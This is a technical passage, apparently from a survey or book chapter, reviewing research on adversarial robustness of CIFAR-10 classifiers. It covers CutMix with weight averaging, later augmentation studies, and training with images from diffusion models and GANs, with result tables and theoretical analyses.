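For the main comparison, DeepMind trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and SiLU for 400 epochs and measured robust accuracy with AA+MT. Crops gave 54.44% with weight averaging and 53.66% without it. In ten repeated runs with averaging, robust accuracy varied by 0.39 points for crops and 0.24 for CutMix. These are the results with averaging from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*:

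| Augmentation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.74% |
| Crops | 54.44% |
| RandAugment, tuned | 55.46% |
| MixUp | 55.62% |
| AutoAugment | 55.68% |
| RandAugment without three harmful distortions | 56.51% |
| CutMix | 57.50% |
| CutMix and the reduced RandAugment | 58.09% |

CutMix gained 3.06 points over crops, about as much as the switch from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 had gained with web images in 2020. The MixUp gain was around one point. (Elsewhere the paper puts it at 0.91 points, which implies 55.35% and not 55.62%.)

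CutMix did not help without weight averaging. The paper's figures imply that a single unaveraged CutMix network had 52.53% robust accuracy, about one point less than the unaveraged network trained with crops. This is consistent with the earlier failures, and the 2021 gain came from combining CutMix with weight averaging.

The gain from averaging depended on the augmentation. Across the strengths tested, the largest gain was 5.79 points with MixUp, 3.14 with CutMix and 2.05 with Cutout, compared with 0.78 for crops. This order fits the hypothesis, since MixUp and CutMix were the two that prevented robust overfitting. However, MixUp's gain was large partly because its accuracy without averaging was low, and its final accuracy was well below that of CutMix.

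The hypothesis doesn't explain why averaging can evidently also help a badly overfitted network. Without any augmentation, not even crops, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. This gain of 7.47 points was the largest of all, and it came in the network that had presumably overfitted the most.

CutMix helped networks of every size that DeepMind tried, all with weight averaging.

| Network | Clean, crops | Clean, CutMix | Robust, crops | Robust, CutMix |
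|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12% | 80.57% | 50.52% | 52.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68% | 83.35% | 52.52% | 54.80% |
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 86.09% | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 86.18% | 55.13% | 58.09% |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 87.80% | 55.69% | 59.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 87.25% | 57.17% | 60.07% |

The two smallest networks lost clean accuracy with CutMix, while the Wide ResNets gained one or two points, apparently because they were large enough to fit the harder images. The WRN-34-20's 3.6-point gain in robust accuracy overstates the benefit of CutMix, because DeepMind's 2020 recipe had already reached 56.8% using the same network with crops. CutMix improved on that result by about 2.4 points.

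The CutMix network in the last row reached 60.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a new record for training without external data. The previous record, from DeepMind's 2020 study, was 57.20%. The first Auto-PGD attack reduced the network's robust accuracy to 62.65% and the targeted one to 60.07%, and neither FAB nor the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it further. Running Auto-PGD for more than 50 steps also made almost no difference. These results gave no sign that CutMix had produced gradient masking.

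### How strong the augmentation and the average should be

In the NeurIPS paper, Cutout and CutMix both worked best with squares 20 pixels on a side, which cover up to 39% of the image. The preprint gave 18 pixels as the best length for Cutout. MixUp worked best at α = 0.2, where most blends stay close to one of the original images, and its robust accuracy fell steadily as α increased.

DeepMind's explanation is that robust networks need intact low-level features such as edges and textures. Blending two images disturbs these features everywhere, but CutMix and Cutout preserve them in most of the image. The researchers tested this by running RandAugment with one type of distortion at a time. Inverting the colours scored 5 to 7 points below the median distortion, and Posterize, which reduces the number of brightness levels, scored 4.2 points below it at the stronger setting. Solarize, which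 inverts only bright pixels, scored 2.15 points below the median at the weaker setting but half a point above it at the stronger one. They measured these differences on 1,024 validation images, where sampling error alone is about 1.6 points, so the evidence against Solarize is weak. Removing all three distortions raised RandAugment's score from 55.46% to 56.51%.

The preprint and the NeurIPS paper report different results for AutoAugment and RandAugment. In the preprint, both had lower robust accuracy than crops, as in 2020, but in the NeurIPS paper both were about one point higher. For RandAugment, the researchers had switched to an implementation in which a low strength setting really produces weak distortions, and had searched over twelve combinations of settings. RandAugment's settings and code may therefore explain at least some of its failure in 2020.

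The best averaging length also depended on the augmentation. For CutMix, robust accuracy rose with the decay rate τ up to 0.999, the highest value tested, which averages over about 1,000 steps, or ten epochs. For crops, it peaked at τ = 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch. Including older weights helped only if they were about as robust as the current ones. If the 54.44% baseline used τ = 0.999, as the description of the set-up suggests, a better decay rate for crops would shrink the three-point gain somewhat. This is less of a concern for the WRN-70-16 comparison, because the 2020 network used a lower decay rate and was still 2.9 points behind.

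### Other datasets and additional images

CutMix also helped against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 128/255, raising the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 from 74.50% to 76.66% and its clean accuracy from 90.90% to 92.43%.

On CIFAR-100, the same type of network gained 2.6 points of robust accuracy, reaching 33.24%, and 6.1 points of clean accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose from 21.83% to 23.83%. The gain on SVHN, from 56.83% to 57.32%, was barely larger than the usual variation between runs. DeepMind had expected little improvement on SVHN because its photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can add another.

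CutMix helped less when the training set was larger. The preprint reports results for networks trained with a million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and with the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had selected.

| Added images | Network | Crops | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% |
| None | WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| 1,000,000 generated | WRN-28-10 | 60.73% | 60.73% |
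| 1,000,000 generated | WRN-70-16 | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| 500,000 web | WRN-28-10 | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| 500,000 web | WRN-70-16 | 65.88% | 66.56% |

With web images, CutMix made the smaller network, a WRN-28-10, one point worse and the larger one 0.68 points better. DeepMind attributed the drop to a lack of capacity, since the smaller network already struggles to fit the web images. But against ℓ2 perturbations, CutMix improved the same network by 0.88 points, also with web images, so capacity is a limit only for the harder threat model. The network in the last row, with 92.23% clean accuracy, led RobustBench in March 2021.

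New images and augmentation seem to address the same shortage of training data, and new images address it better. Augmented images mostly stay close to pictures that the network has already seen. Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images from each source of augmented or new images and found the most similar picture to each among the training images, the test images and the other images from that source. About 96% of the MixUp images and 94% of the Cutout images were closest to a training image, and under 1% to a test image. For CutMix the shares were 84% and 4%, and for web images they were 30% and 29%.

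### Snapshots as an ensemble

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, and it does better than its members if they make different mistakes. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* explains weight averaging as a cheap ensemble of snapshots, meaning the same network at different points in one training run. The link between averaged weights and averaged predictions requires the network's output f to be nearly linear in its weights. If θ̄ is the average of the snapshots θ₁, θ₂, …, then for each snapshot k

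f(x; θₖ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + (θₖ − θ̄) · ∇_θ f(x; θ̄)

The deviations θₖ − θ̄ sum to zero, so averaging over the snapshots removes the last term. The average prediction is then approximately the prediction of the network with averaged weights.

The explanation requires snapshots that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. To test this, the researchers compared three snapshots from a CutMix run without weight averaging. All three had about the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack. That was roughly a fifth of its errors, since a single unaveraged CutMix network fails on a little under half of the test images.

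They also combined pairs of separately trained networks by averaging their predictions. Two networks trained with crops reached 55.69%, compared with 54.44% for one. Two networks trained with CutMix reached 56.35%, 3.82 points more than one. The paper concludes that CutMix produces more varied networks, but the two single-network baselines are not comparable. The crop baseline used weight averaging, while the CutMix baseline must not have, because the CutMix network with averaged weights reached 57.50%. This difference could explain part of the larger CutMix gain.

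The evidence is consistent with an ensemble effect but doesn't establish it. The argument requires linearity in the weights, whereas DeepMind's 2019 work on local linearity concerned changes to the image. Each snapshot's robust accuracy is also measured against perturbations computed for that snapshot separately. An attacker facing the ensemble would look for one perturbation that fools the combined prediction, and could succeed on images where the snapshots had disagreed.

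A direct test would average the snapshots' predictions, attack that ensemble, and compare it with the network that has the averaged weights. The explanation would be doubtful if the ensemble were much less robust than the averaged network, or if the two often gave different answers. It would also be less convincing if snapshots from training with crops, before they overfit, were just as varied. The main rival explanation is that averaging moves the weights to a flatter region of the loss, and the 2021 experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

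### Augmentation without averaging

Later groups obtained mixed results. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, used plain adversarial training on a ResNet-20, a very small network, and concluded that standard augmentation did not improve robustness. Under 20-step PGD, robust accuracy fell from 42.13% without augmentation to 40.89% with MixUp, 40.72% with CutMix and 36.49% with Cutout. Under CW, an attack that uses a margin loss, it rose from 40.64% to 46.29% with MixUp and 48.35% with CutMix. Each attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so the lower figure for each network is the better estimate. By that measure, MixUp, CutMix and no augmentation are practically equal, at 40.6% to 40.9%. Clean accuracy fell by about 12 points with MixUp and CutMix, probably because the network was too small for them.

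*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) compared five augmentation methods applied at varying frequencies. The newer methods improved robustness only when combined with classical ones such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone. Robustness also depended significantly on how often the methods were applied.

*Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training* (Li and Spratling, 2023) makes the strongest case for augmentation without weight averaging. Li and Spratling distinguished between an augmentation's hardness and its diversity. To measure hardness, they took a network trained adversarially without augmentation and divided its robust accuracy on the original test images by its robust accuracy on augmented ones. For example, robust accuracies of 50% on the originals and 40% on the augmented images give a hardness of 1.25. Diversity is the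 variety of changes an augmentation can make, such as the number of distortion types or of possible positions for a blank square.

Harder augmentations steadily reduced robust overfitting. They also lowered clean accuracy, and they raised robust accuracy only up to a point, after which it fell too. That point depended strongly on the network's capacity, which may be why CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of small networks in DeepMind's tests. More diverse augmentations generally improved both accuracies. In one experiment, Li and Spratling compared a blank square that stayed in the same place throughout training with one of the same size that moved. The moving square gave higher clean and robust accuracy at almost every size.

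Their own scheme, IDBH, applies a flip, a crop, a colour or shape distortion and a random erasure in sequence, each with its own probability. The crop cuts out a region of the image and moves it to a random position. At the end of training, without early stopping or weight averaging, the IDBH network was significantly more robust than the best checkpoint of a network trained with ordinary flips and crops. Augmentation can therefore help without averaging, although adding it improved robustness further.

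Li and Spratling also checked another group's claim that AutoAugment alone greatly improves robustness. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 48.71% with AutoAugment and 48.21% with flips and crops. The weaker PGD attack had overestimated AutoAugment's robustness, so some reported gains from augmentation may not hold under a stronger attack.

*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) independently tests IDBH. With a ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell from 50.66% at the best checkpoint to 50.00% at the end of training, so little robust overfitting remained. The right augmentation hardness differs between networks, so *AROID* (2023) trains a second network to choose the augmentation for each image during training.

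Diversity also seems to matter when some classes have far fewer images than others. On a version of CIFAR-10 with this imbalance, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) found that almost no single distortion improved robustness, but that robustness rose as RandAugment could choose from more of them. Even Solarize, which reduced robustness by itself, helped as part of the larger set. DeepMind had gotten better results after removing Solarize and two other distortions, so a varied mixture may matter more than how well each distortion works alone.

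These gains mostly apply to training on the original images alone. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* confirmed that IDBH was the best of the augmentations it compared in that setting. When generated images were added, no method, including IDBH and CutMix, beat ordinary flips and crops. The paper says this contradicts earlier research and suggests that differences in implementation may be the cause, but DeepMind's WRN-28-10 had also gained no robust accuracy from CutMix with generated images.

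## Training on images from generative models, 2021

In early 2021, DeepMind's best networks had about 57% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and about 66% when also trained on half a million web images. CutMix closed about a third of this gap. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) closed the rest by adding generated images to adversarial training. They trained image generators only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and drew a million or more new images from them. This also removed the need for the withdrawn 80M-TI.

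The result was unexpected because, as Gowal and colleagues noted, researchers widely believed that generated images were too uniform to train better classifiers than the original images could. Earlier defences that used generators, such as PixelDefend, had also failed against stronger attacks. Those defences used the generator to clean up each image before classifying it, whereas DeepMind used it only to prepare training data. The finished classifier is an ordinary network, so AutoAttack can test it in the usual way.

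### The method

The procedure has three steps. The researchers first train a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original images. They then sample new images from the generator and let the classifier assign each one a pseudo-label ŷ(x). Finally, they train the robust network on both sets:

min over θ of α · E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of cross-entropy( f(x + δ), y ) ] + (1 − α) · E₍ₓ₎ [ max over δ in S of cross-entropy( f(x + δ), ŷ(x) ) ]

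The first term averages over the labeled CIFAR-10 images, and the second averages over the generated ones. The second term is the UAT-FT loss of 2019 with generated images in place of web images. The mixing factor α is the share of original images in each batch. At α = 1 the method is plain adversarial training, and at α = 0 the robust network trains only on generated images. The CIFAR-10 experiments used TRADES instead of the adversarial cross-entropy in both terms.

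For CIFAR-10, the pseudo-labels came from a WRN-28-10 with 95.68% clean accuracy. The standard generated set had a million images, 100,000 for each class, and training lasted the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10. With α = 0.3, training would use each original image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

The most useful images came from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, a type of generator that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel had introduced in 2020. It learns to remove noise from images. To prepare a training example, the trainer takes a real image x_0, chooses a noise level t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise z:

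x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · z

The number a_t falls from almost 1 at t = 1 to almost 0 at t = 1,000, so the first level barely changes the image and the last leaves practically nothing but noise. The network receives x_t and t, and learns to predict z by minimising the squared error.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, and receives noise of 1.0 at a level where a_t = 0.5. The noisy value is 0.707 × 0.4 + 0.707 × 1.0, or about 0.99. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, the implied original value is (0.99 − 0.707 × 0.9) / 0.707, or about 0.5. The prediction depends on the surrounding pixels, because the network can separate noise from image only by using patterns it learned from its training images.

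To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1,000 and repeats one update until it reaches t = 0:

x_{t−1} = ( x_t − b_t / √(1 − a_t) · ẑ ) / √(1 − b_t) + s_t · n

Here ẑ is the predicted noise and b_t is the small amount of noise variance that separates level t from level t − 1. The update subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise n of size s_t. The sampler removes noise gradually because at high noise levels many different images could match the noisy input, and the network's estimate is a blurred average of them. Over many small steps, a rough layout forms first, followed by finer details. Different random numbers lead to different images. DeepMind's DDPM for CIFAR-10 didn't use class labels, so a classifier had to label the generated images afterwards.

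### Blurred images from a Gaussian fit

Gowal and colleagues tried an extremely crude generator before turning to modern ones. They hypothesised that additional images help if they are diverse and complement the training set, meaning they come from roughly the same distribution without duplicating the training images. If so, even poor-quality images might be somewhat useful.

For each class, the researchers took the 5,000 training images and used principal component analysis to describe each image by 200 numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. They computed the mean and covariance of these 200 numbers, drew new sets of 200 from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance, and converted them back into pixels. The images are blurry patches of colour in which a person could hardly recognise an aeroplane or a frog. The researchers made 100,000 images per class and did not filter them.

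A WRN-28-10 trained on 80% real images and 20% Gaussian images had 55.37% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% for real images alone. This gain of 0.93 points is about as large as the gain from TRADES or weight averaging in DeepMind's 2020 study. The exact gain is uncertain because ten runs of the baseline varied by 0.39 points and 80% was the best of several proportions. But every proportion of real images between 50% and 90% improved on the baseline, so the improvement is unlikely to be pure chance. With less than 50% real images, robust accuracy fell.

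### Four generators compared

The main comparison used a million images from each of four generators, all trained only on CIFAR-10. The very deep variational autoencoder (VDVAE) learns to compress images into codes and reconstruct them, and it makes new images by decoding random codes. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The fourth generator was the DDPM. For VDVAE and BigGAN, the researchers drew five million images and kept the 100,000 per class that the ordinary classifier was most confident about.

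The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + trace( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2 · (Σ_real Σ_gen)^½ )

A lower FID is better, but a generator that had memorised the training set would get an almost perfect FID while adding nothing to it. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduced two more measures, complementarity and coverage, also based on Inception features.

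To measure complementarity, they repeated the nearest-neighbour comparison they had made for MixUp and CutMix, using 10,000 images from each generator. If a generator drew from the true distribution, about a third of its images' nearest neighbours would be training images, a third test images and a third other generated images. Too many neighbours in the training set suggest copying, while too many among the generated images suggest that the generator's images are too similar to each other or unlike real ones. Coverage is the share of training or test images that are the nearest real neighbour of at least one generated image. For comparison, real training images cover 52.27% of the test set.

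| Source of images | FID | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among generated | Test images covered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 12.24% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 33.76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 39.06% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 48.29% | 58.17% |
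| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 49.10% | 60.73% |

The last column gives the result for a WRN-28-10 at the best mix for each generator. The DDPM added 6.29 points to the baseline of 54.44%, and StyleGAN2 added 3.73. VDVAE images had a far better FID than the Gaussian blurs but were hardly more useful.

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the DDPM, but the robust network trained with its images was 2.56 points worse. Gowal and colleagues pointed to StyleGAN2's less even distribution of neighbours, which they took as a sign of slight memorisation. The evidence for memorisation is weak, because StyleGAN2's images had a training image as nearest neighbour only 0.91 points more often than a test image, which is little more than the sampling error for 10,000 images. When the researchers repeated the measurement with features from a different network, the DDPM showed a larger difference,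 with 31.20% of neighbours in the training set and 26.39% in the test set. They did not report a StyleGAN2 result with those features. StyleGAN2 differed more clearly from the DDPM in how often its images had another generated image as nearest neighbour. This happened more often with StyleGAN2, which suggests that its images were somewhat less varied.

At the best mix for clean accuracy, StyleGAN2 images raised it by 3.45 points, while DDPM images raised it by only 2.05. StyleGAN2 images were therefore good training material for ordinary recognition, and their shortcomings mattered mainly under attack.

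### Proxy distributions and robust discriminators

A group led from Princeton studied the same question independently. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, call the generator's output a proxy distribution and ask when robustness on it carries over to real images. They define a classifier's average robustness as the expected distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Their main theorem states that, for any classifier h,

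| Rob(h, generated) − Rob(h, real) | ≤ W(generated, real)

where W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs generated images with real images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and then averages over the classes. The two distributions must contain the classes in the same proportions.

To see why the bound holds, suppose a generated image of a cat is at distance t from the real image it is paired with, and the nearest misclassified input is at distance r from the generated image. That input is then between r − t and r + t from the real image. The robustness of the two images therefore differs by at most t, and averaging over all pairs gives the theorem. The bound is informative only when W is small compared with the perturbation radius, which is hard to check because W is very hard to estimate from samples of images.

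Sehwag and colleagues therefore proposed a measurable substitute. They train a discriminator, a network that classifies images as real or generated. An ordinary discriminator is no help in ranking generators, since even a four-layer network could recognise the output of every generator they tried almost perfectly. All generators evidently leave faint traces. The researchers instead let an attacker perturb the images by up to ε and trained the discriminator adversarially. If R(ε) is the accuracy of the best discriminator under this attack, their measure is

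ARC = ∫ ( R(ε) − ½ ) dε, from ε = 0 to infinity

When generated images differ from real ones only in faint traces, R(ε) drops to ½, the level of guessing, at a very small ε, and ARC is close to zero. In the theory, W is always at least four times ARC.

To test the measure, they trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images, and measured its robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

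| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC puts all seven generators in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 5,040 times. FID is off by 1.7 places on average, and it ranks two GANs with poor robustness above two that do much better. StyleGAN's failure is better explained by how its images differ from photographs than by memorisation. Those differences survive small perturbations, and a robust network presumably learns from them, whereas the differences in the DDPM's images disappear under a perturbation smaller than those used in adversarial training.

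The full method mixes real and generated images much as DeepMind's does. With it, DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-10 from 53.1% to 60.6%, above the 59.53% of Carmon and colleagues' network, which had used real web images. StyleGAN images lowered robust accuracy to 52.5%, although StyleGAN2 had helped in DeepMind's experiments. The results may differ because DeepMind tuned the mix separately for each generator.

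Sehwag and colleagues also measured certified accuracy using randomized smoothing. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a WRN-28-10 trained with ten million DDPM images reached 66.2%, compared with the 63.8% that Carmon and colleagues had reported with web images. Using the discriminator to select the most realistic images raised robust accuracy by only 0.5 points under the ℓ∞ threat model and 0.2 under ℓ2.

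### How generated images can help without new information

The generator, the classifier that assigns pseudo-labels and the robust network all learn from the same 50,000 photographs. Apart from those photographs, the generated images depend only on random numbers and the generator's design. Even a million generated images can't add information about cats or trucks that the photographs lack.

This objection is decisive in the simple Gaussian problem from 2018, where the learner averages its labeled examples to get an estimate w of the class mean. If it then draws a million new examples from a Gaussian distribution around w and averages those, it gets w again. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator as an intermediate step, so generated data can't make up for a true lack of information.

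The gain on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from information about robust classification that the 50,000 training images already contained but plain adversarial training failed to use. In the Gaussian problem, the averaging rule already makes nearly the best use of the data, so a generator has nothing to add. Adversarial training of a deep network uses data much less efficiently. The network fits its training images almost perfectly and then fails on new ones, while a diffusion model trained on the same images can produce new, varied and mostly realistic pictures.

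Xing, Song and Cheng, in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper, worked this out for linear and logistic regression. They start from a difference between ordinary and robust models. The best ordinary model depends only on how the label y relates to the input x. The best robust model also depends on how the inputs themselves are distributed, which unlabeled or generated inputs can help to estimate. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ, if θ_0 is the best ordinary model, the best model against ℓ2 perturbations is

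θ_ε = ( I + λ Σ⁻¹ )⁻¹ θ_0

where λ is a positive number that depends on the attack strength. Suppose there are two inputs with equal weights of 1 in θ_0, and that they vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. With λ = 1, the robust weights are 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The robust model relies mostly on the input that varies widely, because an attacker's small change matters less there. A learner who misjudges the variances gets these weights wrong even if its estimate of θ_0 is perfect.

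A generator with suitable built-in assumptions can estimate the distribution better than adversarial training does from the same examples. In Xing and colleagues' example, inputs that are far apart in some ordering are almost uncorrelated. A generator can set the estimated covariances of distant pairs to zero, which makes its estimate of Σ much more accurate. The standard adversarial loss doesn't use this information. For photographs, the corresponding assumptions would be those in the DDPM's architecture and training, but this is only an analogy because the proofs don't cover deep networks.

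The paper splits the final model's error into error from wrong pseudo-labels and error from unrealistic generated inputs. In ordinary training with unlimited pseudo-labeled data, the error from wrong labels equals the whole error of the original classifier, because the new model learns to reproduce that classifier. Under attack, the error from wrong labels is smaller than the error of plain adversarial training, and the difference grows with the strength of the attack. This fits the observation that pseudo-labeled data improve robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

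Images from a bad generator can still help a little because additional images reduce the variance of the estimate. Unrealistic images also introduce a bias that grows with their share of the training data, so they help only when that share is small. DeepMind's Gaussian images helped at a share of 20% and did harm above 50%.

The theory also supports weighting the two kinds of data, as DeepMind did with α. Xing and colleagues proved that with the best weight, more generated data always help, whatever their quality. They tested an algorithm that adjusts the weight early in training. Their small test task was to tell aeroplanes from cars, using 1,000 labeled images and 2,000 unlabeled ones, half of which showed other things. Robust accuracy was 76.1% with equal weights, 79.4% with the algorithm and 79.6% with the best fixed weight. Except in the example with distant inputs, however, the theory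 assumes that the generator is independent of the labeled data, which was not true of DeepMind's generators.

In a follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing (2023) considered problems with about as many dimensions as labeled examples and found that the model with the best clean accuracy is not always the best source of pseudo-labels. In a simulation with 50 labeled examples and 200 dimensions, ordinary regression did best with almost no penalty on large weights. When the same regression supplied labels for adversarial training, the best penalty was about 1 at an attack strength of 0.3 and about 3 at 0.5. Xing later extended the analysis to two-layer neural networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*.

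### Conditions under which generated images would be enough

Gowal and colleagues analyzed theoretically when training on generated images alone would make a network as robust as training on unlimited real images with true labels. They call an image realistic if it could occur in the true distribution, and they assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within one perturbation of each other.

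For a network of limited capacity, it is enough that the ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly and that the generator's distribution matches the true one exactly. The proof is immediate, because the two training problems are then identical.

For a network of unlimited capacity, the generator's distribution can be quite different from the true one. The pseudo-labels must still be right on realistic images, and two weaker conditions replace the identical distributions:

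- The generator never produces an adversarial example for the ordinary classifier, meaning an image within the perturbation radius of a realistic image that gets a different pseudo-label.
- The generator has some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of realistic images.

If no generated image carries a conflicting label, a network with unlimited capacity can fit all of them and the images near them without error. Since the generated images reach every region of realistic images, the network is then also robust on those. Fitting unrealistic images as well doesn't reduce this robustness, because the network's capacity is unlimited. In a network with limited capacity, training on blurry images leaves less capacity for photographs.

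All of these conditions are idealisations. The ordinary classifier was wrong on about 4% of test images, and no real generator matches the true distribution exactly. The condition that the generator produces no adversarial examples is reasonable as an approximation, because random sampling rarely hits one and even strong attacks without gradients need thousands of attempts. But it can't hold strictly for a generator that reaches every possible image, since adversarial examples for an ordinary network fill small regions of the image space. The Gaussian fit also fails the coverage condition, taken literally, because its images come from 200 numbers per class and can't reach most of the 3,072-dimensional image space. The conditions therefore give an intuition for the 0.93-point gain but don't prove that it should occur. They also assume unlimited generated data, so they don't predict how much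 a million images should help.

In one of three experiments that tested what happens when a condition fails, the researchers trained on a million DDPM images but took the pseudo-labels from less accurate classifiers. With labels from a classifier that was 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy and a WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%, compared with 60.73% and 63.58% when the classifier was 95.68% accurate. A drop of about 21 points in classifier accuracy thus lowered robust accuracy by 2.58 and 3.75 points. DeepMind had found a similar tolerance of wrong labels in 2019 when training on unlabeled images.

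The other two experiments needed a true distribution that the researchers could sample at will, so they used BigGAN. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and Gaussian blurs, and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of blurs fell, networks of every size became almost perfectly robust, and size mattered less. However, BigGAN images are an easy test. In a separate experiment, a WRN-28-10 trained on BigGAN images classified about 95% of new BigGAN images correctly under attack, but only 43.34% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

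To test coverage, the researchers kept the share of blurs at 99% and used BigGAN images from zero to ten classes for the remaining 1%. Robustness rose with the number of classes, and it rose much more for large networks. With all ten classes present, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the ResNet-18. This agrees with the prediction that a large network can make up for a poor generator as long as its training data includes some realistic images of every kind. However, that condition applies to every region of the space of images, and the experiment varied coverage only by whole classes.

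### Results with one million and 100 million images

The final networks used DDPM images. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the same type of network trained without generated images.

| Benchmark | Network | Generated images | Clean | Robust | Robust without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 85.97% | 60.73% | 54.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% | 57.14% |
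| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35% | 58.50% | 50.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% | 54.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% | 57.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 90.83% | 78.31% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 60.46% | 33.49% | 30.03% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 94.15% | 60.90% | 56.83% |
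| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | From an ImageNet generator | 60.95% | 26.66% | 21.56% |

The ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images was more robust than the WRN-70-16 trained without any, although it has about 11 million weights, less than a twentieth as many. Going from one million to 100 million images raised the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy by 2.5 points. However, the runs with 100 million images also lasted 2,000 epochs. The NeurIPS paper gives 400 epochs for the networks trained with a million images, while the earlier preprint by Rebuffi and colleagues gives 800 for networks with the same accuracies. The comparison therefore changes both the number of images, by a factor of 100, and the length of training, by a factor of at least 2.5.

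The two changes probably depend on each other. Over 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, the network processes 100 million images, so it trains on each generated image at most about once. It can't overfit to individual generated images, which makes such long training worthwhile. In the preprint, a million images from the DDPM were already enough to prevent robust overfitting, but images from BigGAN and VDVAE did not prevent it.

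On CIFAR-100, generated images gave 33.49% robust accuracy, barely above the 33.24% from CutMix. CutMix also raised clean accuracy by six points, while generated images lowered it slightly. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels was right only 80% of the time. For TinyImageNet, the researchers used a DDPM trained on the full ImageNet collection, which has more than twice as many photographs of each class. The five-point gain therefore doesn't show how much a generator can help when trained only on the benchmark's own data. Against ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, DDPM images and CutMix worked well together, reaching 80.38%, close to the 80.53% that DeepMind had achieved with web images in 2020.

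The 66.10% result was the most striking because, according to the paper, it beat every RobustBench entry that had used external data. The best such entry in the paper's list was DeepMind's WRN-70-16 from 2020, at 65.87%. The 0.23-point difference is within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test, and the older network had higher clean accuracy (91.10% against 88.74%). The list also omits the 66.56% network that DeepMind trained with web images and CutMix in March 2021, possibly because the paper counted unreviewed work only if it was more than two months old. The paper's appendix describes the generated images as matching the web images, which fits these results better than saying they beat them.

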